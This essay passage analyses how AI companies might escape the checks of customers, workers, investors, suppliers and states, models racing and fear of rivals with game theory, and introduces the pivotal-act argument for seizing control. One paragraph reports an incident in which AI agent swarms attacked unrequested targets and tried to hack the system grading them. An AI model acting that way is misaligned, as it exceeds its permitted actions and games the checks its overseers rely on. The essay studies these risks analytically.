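*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, which economists call the resource curse. One cause is that a government funded by oil gains little from educating its people. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten an organisation's hold on power. AI that replaced human labour would weaken both reasons, and unlike oil it would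 not run out.

Oil alone does not determine how a government behaves. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of two autocracies with similar resource income per person, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in its oil fund. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a state with AI surveillance and armed drones, so they put more hope in democratic institutions and in spreading AI widely.

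Technology can also make leaders depend on more people. Drago and Laine borrow an example from other scholars, in which bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could fight with it dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Cheap open-weight models might also spread power and wealth, as long as they stay nearly as capable as the best closed ones.

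*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone planning it. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so most economic activity consists of people making things for other people. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot function without them. If AI did most of the work, strikes and boycotts would lose their force, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that did not.

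*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters here because, if progress stopped while a few essential tasks still needed people, those people would keep their leverage.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group could use AI to take over a state. It points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers. Soldiers can refuse illegal orders, officials can resign, and workers can strike or alert the public. AI systems loyal to one leader would do none of these things, and the leader could later use them to replace even the people who had supported the coup.

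The danger they describe requires AI far more capable than today's. They do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to institutional leaders by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms. If developers trained an AI workforce to refuse illegal orders, and the training held, it would preserve part of the check that human workers provide. How much restraint is lost therefore depends on both how many people AI replaces and whose instructions it follows.

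### Customers

Customers can withhold revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to an amended filing that also disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Of these commitments, $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights, and some payments run to 2045 (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026). The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

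| Anthropic's position, autumn 2026 | Amount | Years of revenue at the third-quarter pace |
|---|---|---|
| Stated commitments | $895.4 billion | 13 |
| Stated commitments without conditions or termination rights | $681.6 billion | 10 |
| Estimated computing payments outside the total | $150–175 billion | 2 to 3 |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit | $146.6 billion | 2 |

Revenue grew by 47% in one quarter, so these ratios overstate the burden. But if sales stopped, Anthropic's cash and credit would cover operating expenses at the third-quarter level of $17.5 billion for only about two years, even before its commitments grew. Customers also have some bargaining power. Price cuts and discounts reduced the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

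Without its present customers, an AI company would have to earn money from its models in another way, such as by designing drugs or writing software to sell under its own name. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to try this while also collecting rents from everyone else who uses their systems. The company would then depend less on any particular buyer but would still need buyers.

Drago and Laine also imagine an economy in which AI firms, landowners and energy companies trade mainly with one another, and ordinary consumers hardly matter. An AI company in that economy would have fewer customers, and each could do it more harm by leaving. It could give up customers entirely only if it made everything it now buys, including chips and electricity. No AI company is close to doing that. Anthropic's growing use of its own models may improve its research, but it does not itself bring in revenue.

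### Employees

Employees can withhold their skills and tell outsiders what they have seen. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

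The board had the legal authority to choose the chief executive, but it could not run the company without the staff. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's terms, the employees were part of the winning coalition. They used their veto to protect the chief executive from the directors whose job was to oversee him, so it did not restrain him. They also had money at stake in a planned sale of employee shares.

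If AI had been able to do the employees' work, the board could have accepted their resignations, and a chief executive who controlled the AI could have ignored a staff revolt against him. Automation would transfer the employees' leverage to whoever could instruct the AI. In a dispute between a board and a chief executive, whoever could do so might not have the legal right to.

Anthropic has automated much of its programming. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that Claude writes 90% of the company's code and that Anthropic considers a drastic acceleration imminent. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) puts the share for September above 90% and describes a 45-fold rise in productivity. That figure measures how much code each engineer contributes compared with 2024, and the amount of useful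 work has surely grown by less.

Writing code is only part of AI research. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, 2026) reported the company's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervise the work. Claude did not yet lead the other 74%, so a mass resignation would still do enormous damage. Engineers who no longer write code can also refuse to approve it, though a company in a hurry might stop asking for their approval.

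Anthropic has written a paper on what would happen if automation went much further. In one of the futures it describes, people still choose the direction of research while companies of 100 people do the work of organisations with 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

A leader would find it much easier to win over 100 people than 5,000. The engineer from the opening section would want at least an 80% chance of success before risking the present job for a prize worth 1.5 times as much. To persuade that engineer to accept a 33% chance, the leader would have to raise the prize to 5 times the value of the job, an increase of 3.5 times that value. For 5,000 such engineers, the increase would total 17,500 times the value of one job, compared with 350 times for 100 engineers.

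A plan is also easier to keep secret when fewer people know about it. If each person independently had a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10% with ten people, 63% with 100, and nearly 100% with 5,000.

However, the people who remain may become harder to replace. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything. Similarly, the last hundred researchers at an AI company might be able to stop a project that no single researcher among 5,000 could. Whether they would do so depends largely on who they are. Drago and Laine expect companies to replace junior staff first and work upwards until only top executives are left. Those executives would probably be closer to the leader and own more of the company than the people it had let go.

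### Investors

Investors can refuse to provide new money. Anthropic's stated commitments exceed its cash and credit by about $750 billion, which it will have to cover with future sales or new funding. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Nolan reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on computing bought under expensive short-term deals, and that it remained profitable on an adjusted basis.

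Even without AI replacing investors, the company would stop depending on them once its ordinary profits could pay for new computing power. Google already pays for much of its AI research with income from advertising. Anthropic is close to breaking even, but its plans require far more money than it earns.

Anthropic's stock-market listing also makes it answerable to public shareholders. They cannot take back money the company has already raised, but they can sell their shares, which can lower the share price and make it more expensive to raise more money and to pay staff in stock. Listed companies must also publish regular accounts and disclose serious risks. A company that secretly diverted most of its computing power to an attempt at political control would have to mislead its shareholders, which would expose its executives to fraud charges.

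Shareholders have little reason to oppose market dominance, since it would make them richer. Their interests conflict with a leader's mainly when the leader wants something unprofitable. Anthropic's legal form makes it harder for shareholders to win such a conflict. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust also has a growing right to elect directors, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes, and the founders hold extra voting power. These arrangements let the company turn down profitable but dangerous business. They would also make it easier for leaders who believed humanity needed them in charge to put that belief ahead of sales.

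### Chips, power and factories

Suppliers can withhold the machines that everything else runs on. InterCapital, an investment firm, lists the terms of three of Anthropic's largest deals. Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which in return promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Broadcom will supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of Google-designed chips from 2027 through 2031. The third deal is with SpaceX, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

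Amazon, Google and SpaceX supply Anthropic but also make competing models. Each would lose a great deal of business by cutting Anthropic off, which ordinarily protects Anthropic. That protection would be much weaker if a supplier thought Anthropic was about to take control of the supplier's market or government.

Anthropic is building its own dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct, to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity. This should reduce what cloud companies can demand from it, but it will still need others to make its chips and generate its electricity.

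Replacing employees makes this dependence stronger, because a company that automates a job spends money on computing power instead of a salary. According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes a future of full recursive self-improvement in which only computing power limits the pace of progress. In that future, a chip supplier could slow the company's research more effectively than its staff could. The company would depend on a few large firms that could each stop its work, rather than on thousands of engineers who could not do so individually.

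An AI company cannot stop depending on these suppliers by writing better software. It can copy a model onto thousands of machines within hours, but a new chip factory takes years to build and relies on specialised equipment and materials from many other firms. AI could design the factory and plan its construction, but people or robots would still have to build it. Forethought's coup report cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and that mass production could cut this below $1. But robots would have to improve a great deal before they could match people at every task, and someone would have to manufacture them in enormous numbers.

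Drago and Laine expect robotics to hold back explosive growth, which is partly why they think several powerful actors are more likely than one dominant company. According to The Next Web, an Anthropic paper makes the related point that even a recursively improving intelligence could not immediately learn what a drug does over decades of use. AI might reduce the number of experiments needed and the mistakes made in building a factory, but some of the waiting would remain.

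Some suppliers can stop a company faster than others. Chips that a company already owns will keep running for years, so a manufacturer that stops deliveries can only limit its growth. The owner of a rented data centre can shut the company out immediately, and the electricity supplier can cut its power just as quickly. If a research race lasted 18 months, as in Gan's scenario, a refusal to sell new chips might come too late. A company that owned its data centres and power plants would be much harder to stop, even if it bought all its chips from others.

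### The state

Even without using force, a government can refuse a company permits and contracts and stop enforcing the company's property rights. To do without the state, a company would need its own means of protecting its buildings and enforcing its agreements. It might be easier to make the state depend on the company.

If AI moved most income from wages to the profits of a few companies, governments would depend on those companies for tax revenue, much as Saudi Arabia depends on oil for about 75% of its revenue. By comparison, Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Kulveit and colleagues write that governments may also come to rely on AI for administration, policing and legal advice. Officials would then hesitate to punish a company if their own offices couldn't operate without its AI.

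The comparison with oil is weaker here because the Saudi state owns its oil. A government that depended on a private AI company's profits would have a strong reason to regulate the company more tightly or take it over. AI could therefore free a company from the state or a state from its citizens, depending on whether the company or the state controls it. Forethought's report lists heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

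This dependence has changed less than a company's dependence on its programmers. People still run government departments and command armies, and soldiers can still refuse orders. According to the report, coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Two of the three dangers in the report would arise only if governments or armed forces put advanced AI into important positions, so they have a chance to decide beforehand whose orders the AI should refuse.

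### Independence without a motive

A company that no longer needed customers, workers or partners could still choose to sell its technology. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that leaders want above all to gain and keep power, and work out what such leaders will do. Because they assume this motive, their theory cannot show that the head of an AI company wants to rule.

The accounting from the opening section supports this. If leaders do not fear a rival and value control no more than selling, they would need at least a 100% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile, however little they would lose by failing. If they value control five times as much as selling, removing the loss from failure lowers the chance they need from 33% to 20%. Independence would also make success more likely, so it could easily change the decision of a leader who already wanted control.

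Forethought's report suggests that leaders may think about seizing power only when they see a clear chance to. Drago and Laine see it as a typical human failure to argue for personal power on altruistic grounds and then use it selfishly. If they are right, the aims a leader states while still dependent on other people are poor evidence of what that leader would do later.

A company might also become independent without anyone intending to use the power that independence brings. Competition already gives it reasons to automate research, own its data centres and finance its own growth, and each step looks sensible to a leader who only wants to sell more. The next chief executive would inherit a company that fewer people could stop. Forethought's paper therefore recommends that AI companies share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties, and adopt security that even senior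 executives cannot bypass, before any leader has reason to resist such limits.

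## Game theory of fearing what a rival would do

A company that no longer depends on anyone else can still prefer selling its technology to ruling. But its leaders might seek control if they feared that a rival would do so first. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can show how strong that fear would have to be to change their decision.

### Two firms that would both rather sell

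In this example, two firms each choose between restraint, which means continuing to sell, and reaching for control. The table gives one firm's payoffs, and the other firm faces the same ones. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival reaches for control |
|---|---|---|
| Firm restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| Firm reaches for control | 3 | 1 |

Neither firm wants to rule, since each gets 4 if both hold back and only 3 if it takes control unopposed. But if its rival seeks control, a firm gets 0 by holding back and 1 by seeking control too.

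Let q be the chance, in the firm's judgement, that the rival will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4q on average, and reaching is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. The firm should restrain itself when:

4q ≥ 1 + 2q, which means q ≥ 1/2

Now suppose its leaders think the rival's victory would be a catastrophe, worth −4 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4q − 4(1 − q), or 8q − 4, and the condition becomes:

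8q − 4 ≥ 1 + 2q, which means q ≥ 5/6

A firm that thinks its rival is 80% likely to show restraint would keep selling in the first case and seek control in the second, even though it values control no more than before.

Each firm also knows that the other is making the same calculation. Suppose each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other's leaders want to rule whatever happens. Each then sees a 90% chance that the other will keep selling, which is above the 83% threshold, so both keep selling. But if each adds a further 10% chance that the other will seek control out of fear, its estimate falls to 80%. Both then seek control, and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of 4.

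More generally, the threshold is F / (F + G). F is what a firm loses by restraining itself rather than reaching for control when its rival reaches for it. G is what the firm gains by restraining itself when its rival does the same. The catastrophe raised F from 1 to 5. If peaceful selling became lucrative enough to raise G to 5 as well, the threshold would return to 50%.

Political scientists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag and all eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the strongest force driving states into such conflicts is how much they would lose if exploited. A hunter who will starve without food today may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions.

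Jervis also pointed out that a state able to survive being exploited can wait to see what others do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself, while Austria had strong neighbours and felt it had to interfere in their affairs early. Like Britain, a company with a long lead or good defences against a rival's AI is better able to wait.

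The two firms could try to coordinate by talking. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thought it farfetched that a small number of states would fail to reach the better outcome if coordination were their only problem. But a firm has little reason to trust its rival's promise of restraint unless it can verify the promise, because a rival that plans to seek control also has reason to make one. That rival gets 3 if the firm restrains itself and only 1 if the firm doesn't.

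### When reassurance does not help

If taking control unopposed is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is still worth 4q, but reaching for control is now worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Reaching is better by 1 whatever the value of q, so both firms reach and get 1 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had shown restraint.

A firm in this position would seek control even if it were certain that its rival would not. Inspections and promises that only reassure it about the rival would therefore not stop it. It would hold back only if something changed the payoffs, such as a penalty for seeking control.

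The 3 represents leaders who see control as a burden, and the 5 represents leaders who would enjoy it. Outsiders may find it hard to tell them apart, because both will speak of dangerous rivals and seek control when q is low. They behave differently only when the rival is visibly restraining itself.

### Cutting corners to finish first

Fear of a rival can also make a firm careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a team can win by being more capable or by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

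A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e, called enmity, measures how much each team dislikes another's victory. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Teams therefore take more risks when they dislike one another more (higher e), when there are more of them (higher n), and when skill matters less (lower µ). The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the model's formulas.

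| Importance of skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. A team that learns it is weak takes big risks to make up for it. When both capabilities are public, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it chooses. If it is 0.3 ahead of a rival it fully detests, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. In the second row, the teams are safer knowing both capabilities than knowing only their own, so more information doesn't always increase the danger.

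Enmity can also determine which kind of game the teams are playing. If two teams know nothing and µ is 1, then at full enmity a team that was sure its rival would be perfectly careful would still benefit from cutting its own safety, ideally to about 82%. The rival would then cut its safety too, and both would settle at 50%. With enmity at 0.5, each team would stay perfectly careful as long as the other did.

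The teams in the model cannot stop one another, but their payoffs show how much each would gain if it could. With µ at 1 and full enmity, each team expects a payoff of 0.25. A team without a rival could take every precaution and get 1, so removing the rival would gain it 0.75. With enmity at 0.5, the gain would be only 0.25.

In the model, safety always slows a team down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disputes this assumption. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that other companies take an interest in those practices after hearing this from a few candidates. If he is right, a company that skimps on safety loses some of its best people, which reduces the advantage of skimping. He accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is also very real.

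### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

War destroys things both sides value, so in principle they could always do better by agreeing to the likely result without fighting. Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. One of his answers is a commitment problem, in which a deal that suits both sides exists but at least one would later have reason to break it.

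Suppose two sides are dividing an income of 100 a year that will continue indefinitely. The stronger side has an 80% chance of winning a fight today, but only a 40% chance from next year on. The winner would take all the income, but the fight would permanently destroy a fifth of it. If they fight now, the stronger side can expect 64 a year and the weaker side 16. Both would prefer a permanent split of 70 to 30.

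This split won't last. Next year the rising side could expect 48 a year from a fight, so it will no longer accept 30, and the declining side can keep at most 52. That is 12 a year less than the declining side could expect from fighting now. The rising side could offer it the whole income this year, but if the declining side cares enough about the future, one good year won't make up for the later losses, and it will fight now.

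Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the same condition explains several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts between one round and the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. If both sides are patient and a fight destroys a fraction d of what they are dividing, the declining side will fight when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d / (1 − d). This threshold is 25 percentage points if a fight destroys a fifth, and just over 5 points if it destroys a twentieth. If a fight destroys half or more, no fall is large enough to make the declining side fight.

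In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion. This can happen without either side misjudging the other or being especially aggressive. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing military power, and Russia could not have credibly promised to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this reasoning caused the war by itself, but thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

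A leading AI company that expects to lose its lead is in a similar position. A rival may sincerely offer to share its technology and leave other companies alone, but if it later gains a decisive strategic advantage, nothing will force it to keep the offer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one of them develops superintelligence.

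Fearon's other main explanation for war is private information that a side has reason to hide or distort. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake without revealing how it planned to win. A company that has a powerful unreleased model and wants to keep its methods secret faces the same difficulty.

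### What changes when the rivals are companies

Fearon compares states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk death in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Companies in the same country have the equivalent of a sheriff, because courts can enforce a licence, a merger or a promise to share profits, and the government can punish a company that tries to disable its competitor. In the terms of the opening section, these powers lower p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and raise L, the loss if it fails.

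Companies can also share their gains more easily than states can. A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength, as European powers did when they let their neighbours take territory in compensation. A company can sell shares. Amazon makes its own models but has also invested in Anthropic, so Anthropic's success would not be a total loss for it. Such cross-ownership lowers e in the racing model.

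The mechanism depends on nobody being able to enforce the deal, and states are only one case of this. Powell found the same mechanism in work on coups and civil wars, and wherever the rule of law is absent. Nobody could enforce a deal between two American AI companies if one were about to become stronger than the courts. An American and a Chinese company are already closer to that situation, because no court has power over both of their governments.

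Competition law might also prohibit rival companies from agreeing to slow down together. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

Companies can also fight in ways that destroy much less than a war does. For example, a company might restrict a rival just by persuading a government to deny it chips. Under Powell's condition, a fight that destroys little is worth starting even to prevent a small expected loss of power. Fear should therefore lead companies to lobby against their rivals long before it leads any of them to attempt a takeover.

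### The fears that companies state

One stated fear is that another developer will be careless. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei described the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. He also wrote that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A company that admits this can argue for common safety rules, but it has a weak case that everyone would be safe if it alone were in charge.

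OpenAI's founders worried from the start about what Google's DeepMind would do. Companies now most often express fear about China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies must lead in AI, and gives several reasons. AI could replace the people authoritarian rulers need for surveillance and repression. A country with the best AI could deploy new military capabilities within weeks. Chinese labs also take fewer precautions. Only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models.

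Anthropic wants the United States to tighten its chip controls and stop Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models. It believes these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would give American companies time to be careful. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead might spend six months on safety, whereas evenly matched rivals would face a dilemma with "no options". This reasoning closely follows the racing model, in which a leader can take only as much care as its lead allows.

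Anthropic applies similar reasoning to itself. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, its revised policy commits it to delaying dangerous development only while it believes it has a significant lead. A company that believed it was losing its lead would then have less reason to be careful just as its fear was growing.

Critics dispute several steps in the argument about China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarianism describes how a country treats its own people, and that the danger to others depends on whether the country is aggressive. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead would allow either country to do. Military drones need factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers as well as a good model. He also finds it odd to warn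 that AI may escape human control and then assume that it will faithfully serve whichever government builds it first.

These objections weaken the claim that a small Chinese lead would be a disaster, but they don't remove the concern. A government that already uses AI for repression would probably use better AI for more of it, and a large enough lead could matter militarily whatever that government intends now. But this argument supports a lead for democratic countries, not power for any one company. Anthropic asks elected governments to restrict China and leaves the decision to them. A company that took control itself would also escape the human checks whose loss makes automated repression so dangerous. It would need a separate argument for trusting its own leaders, such as the one for a pivotal act that stops all dangerous projects at once.

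### How the leader looks to its rivals

Both players in the two-firm game face the same payoffs, so the rival can fear the leader for the same reasons the leader fears it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

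A longer American lead gives American companies time for precautions, but it also puts China in the position of the declining side in Powell's model. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He cites an FP Analytics report from March 2025, which suggested that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

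Competing companies could reason in the same way, though they have fewer means of attack. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads others to race. If so, a leader that speeds up because it fears what its rivals will do gives them good reason to do it.

### A pause and an international deal

Amodei now wants AI companies to slow down, but not to stop. In his November essay, he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. According to Bauschard, Amodei argued in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

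The AI Futures Project replied on 1 December with *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), which proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

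The two sides disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of 12 to 24 months might provide that time, but in May Anthropic cited only uncertain estimates that American models were at least several months ahead of China's. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will require slowing down for many years. No likely lead is that long, so if he is right, a country won't have enough time to make AI safe while staying ahead unless there is an agreement.

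In the two-firm game, Lifland's proposal amounts to one firm restraining itself first and watching what its rival does. Jervis's argument suggests this is sensible only if the first mover can survive being exploited for a while. With the American lead, a short pause meets that condition. The pause would become a gamble if it outlasted the lead and nobody could tell what Chinese labs were doing.

Some ways of slowing AI development would use up less of a lead over China. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. A lead of several months could outlast either delay,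 so fear of China is a poor reason to reject these measures, though both delays are far shorter than the many years Lifland wants.

### When verification removes the motive

Fear of a rival gives a firm much less reason to seek control if each firm can detect the other's attempt in time to respond. In the version of the game with the −4 payoff, suppose that early detection turns a one-sided attempt into one where both firms reach for control and get 1 each. The threshold for restraint then falls from 83% to 56% if each firm would detect the other's attempt half the time, and to 28% if it would detect it 80% of the time.

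Early detection can also work in the prisoner's dilemma, by acting as a penalty. A firm that seeks control gets 5 if nobody notices and 1 if its rival responds in time. Once the chance of a timely response exceeds 25%, seeking control is worth less than the 4 the firm would get by continuing to sell. The inspectors don't have to be very good, but the rival or the government must still be able to stop the attempt after they report it.

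*When do power shifts lead to war* finds something similar for states that might arm themselves. If rivals could see perfectly whether a state was arming, peace would always hold, because the state would expect an attack if it armed and so would not do it. If the state can hide its arming, rivals may attack on suspicion, sometimes when it is not arming. Secret AI research creates the same problem, because outsiders can't easily tell an honest company with a locked data centre from a dishonest one.

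This is compatible with *Racing to the Precipice*, where more information usually made the race more dangerous, because the two works concern different information. Armstrong and colleagues let the teams know one another's capabilities, which helped each team judge whether cutting corners was worthwhile. Their model did not include inspectors who could confirm that a rival was taking precautions. A sensible arrangement would therefore report on a company's conduct while keeping its exact progress confidential.

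The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could do this. They would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, check that it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic has begun working with some. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's plan for slowing down, as one would expect from firms willing to restrain themselves if others did. They gave up nothing by approving, though. Karpf also points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

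An agreement can also make losing less frightening. Jervis discusses a proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country. The guarantee would have made them more likely to stay, because nobody would have needed to hurry to leave before the others. AI companies could similarly agree that the winner of the race would share its profits with the losers. In the original game, a guarantee that raised the payoff for being exploited from 0 to 0.5 would lower the threshold from 50% to 33%.

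The guarantee is only as reliable as the power that enforces it, so the commitment problem remains. An inspector can confirm that a company is keeping its promises today, but not that it will keep them once nobody can force it to. A limit on the pace of research would help, because power would shift less between rounds of bargaining. But it would not be enough if power kept shifting for years, since a patient leader would still compare a fight today with the settlement it would eventually have to accept.

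## The argument for a pivotal act

Some people who worry about human extinction argue that the first group with a powerful AI it can control should use it to stop every other dangerous project. They call this a pivotal act. A company whose leaders thought everyone would otherwise die could seek control for this reason, even if it cared little about profit or power.

### What counts as pivotal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the term "pivotal act." It once covered any event, good or bad, that would make a large difference a billion years later. Since late 2021, researchers have used it only for good events that settle humanity's future or drastically improve the odds. One explanation compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace turns up. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that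 turns out badly. Changing the deck so that 90% of the aces are red instead of 10% would be pivotal. Going from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

The definition is deliberately narrow, because people can claim some indirect benefit to the distant future for almost any project, but many used the term more broadly anyway. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* says that the term began to spread in 2020 and 2021, and suggests that most people picked it up from context without reading the definition.

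A pivotal act does not have to involve force. One example is using an AI to run fifty human researchers as computer simulations at 10,000 times normal speed. Each could do 27 years of safety research in a day, and nobody would lose any property. Most of the dispute is about forcible acts, which are also the ones that would give a company control over others.

### The argument in five steps

Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin*, on the website of MIRI, contains most of the premises:

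1. Several groups will become able to build AI that could kill everyone.
2. One careless group is enough to cause the catastrophe.
3. Persuasion, agreements and laws will not stop all of these groups in time.
4. A group with a powerful AI that it could control would be able to stop them.
5. The first such group should therefore do so.

On the first premise, Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leader can destroy the world, five others will be able to, followed by weaker and weaker groups. Dangerous abilities do spread this way. In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a prototype computer worm that runs an open-weight model on the machines it hijacks. The model fits on a single chip, and Clark estimates that a full attack succeeds about 37% of the time. This worm is nowhere near able to cause extinction, but if a future open-weight model could, shutting down the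 five biggest companies would not be enough, because other people would already have copies.

The second premise is open to doubt. One reader of a 2022 post on pivotal acts asked why a safe leading AI couldn't protect people while other projects continued, for instance by producing vaccines quickly or deterring attackers. Its head start might also let the leader gain influence peacefully. The reader conceded that attack is often easier than defence, and that a cautious leader might fall behind less cautious projects. The premise therefore depends on whether defences can keep up with every new weapon.

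Yudkowsky doubts that anyone is on course to satisfy the fourth premise. *AGI Ruin* mainly warns that developers do not know how to control such systems, so a company could accept nearly all of it and conclude that it should not build the AI.

### Why a modest action would not be enough

To show how much power a pivotal act requires, Yudkowsky uses the example of destroying all the world's AI chips. He says he doesn't advocate this, and calls it a mild overestimate of what a group would have to do.

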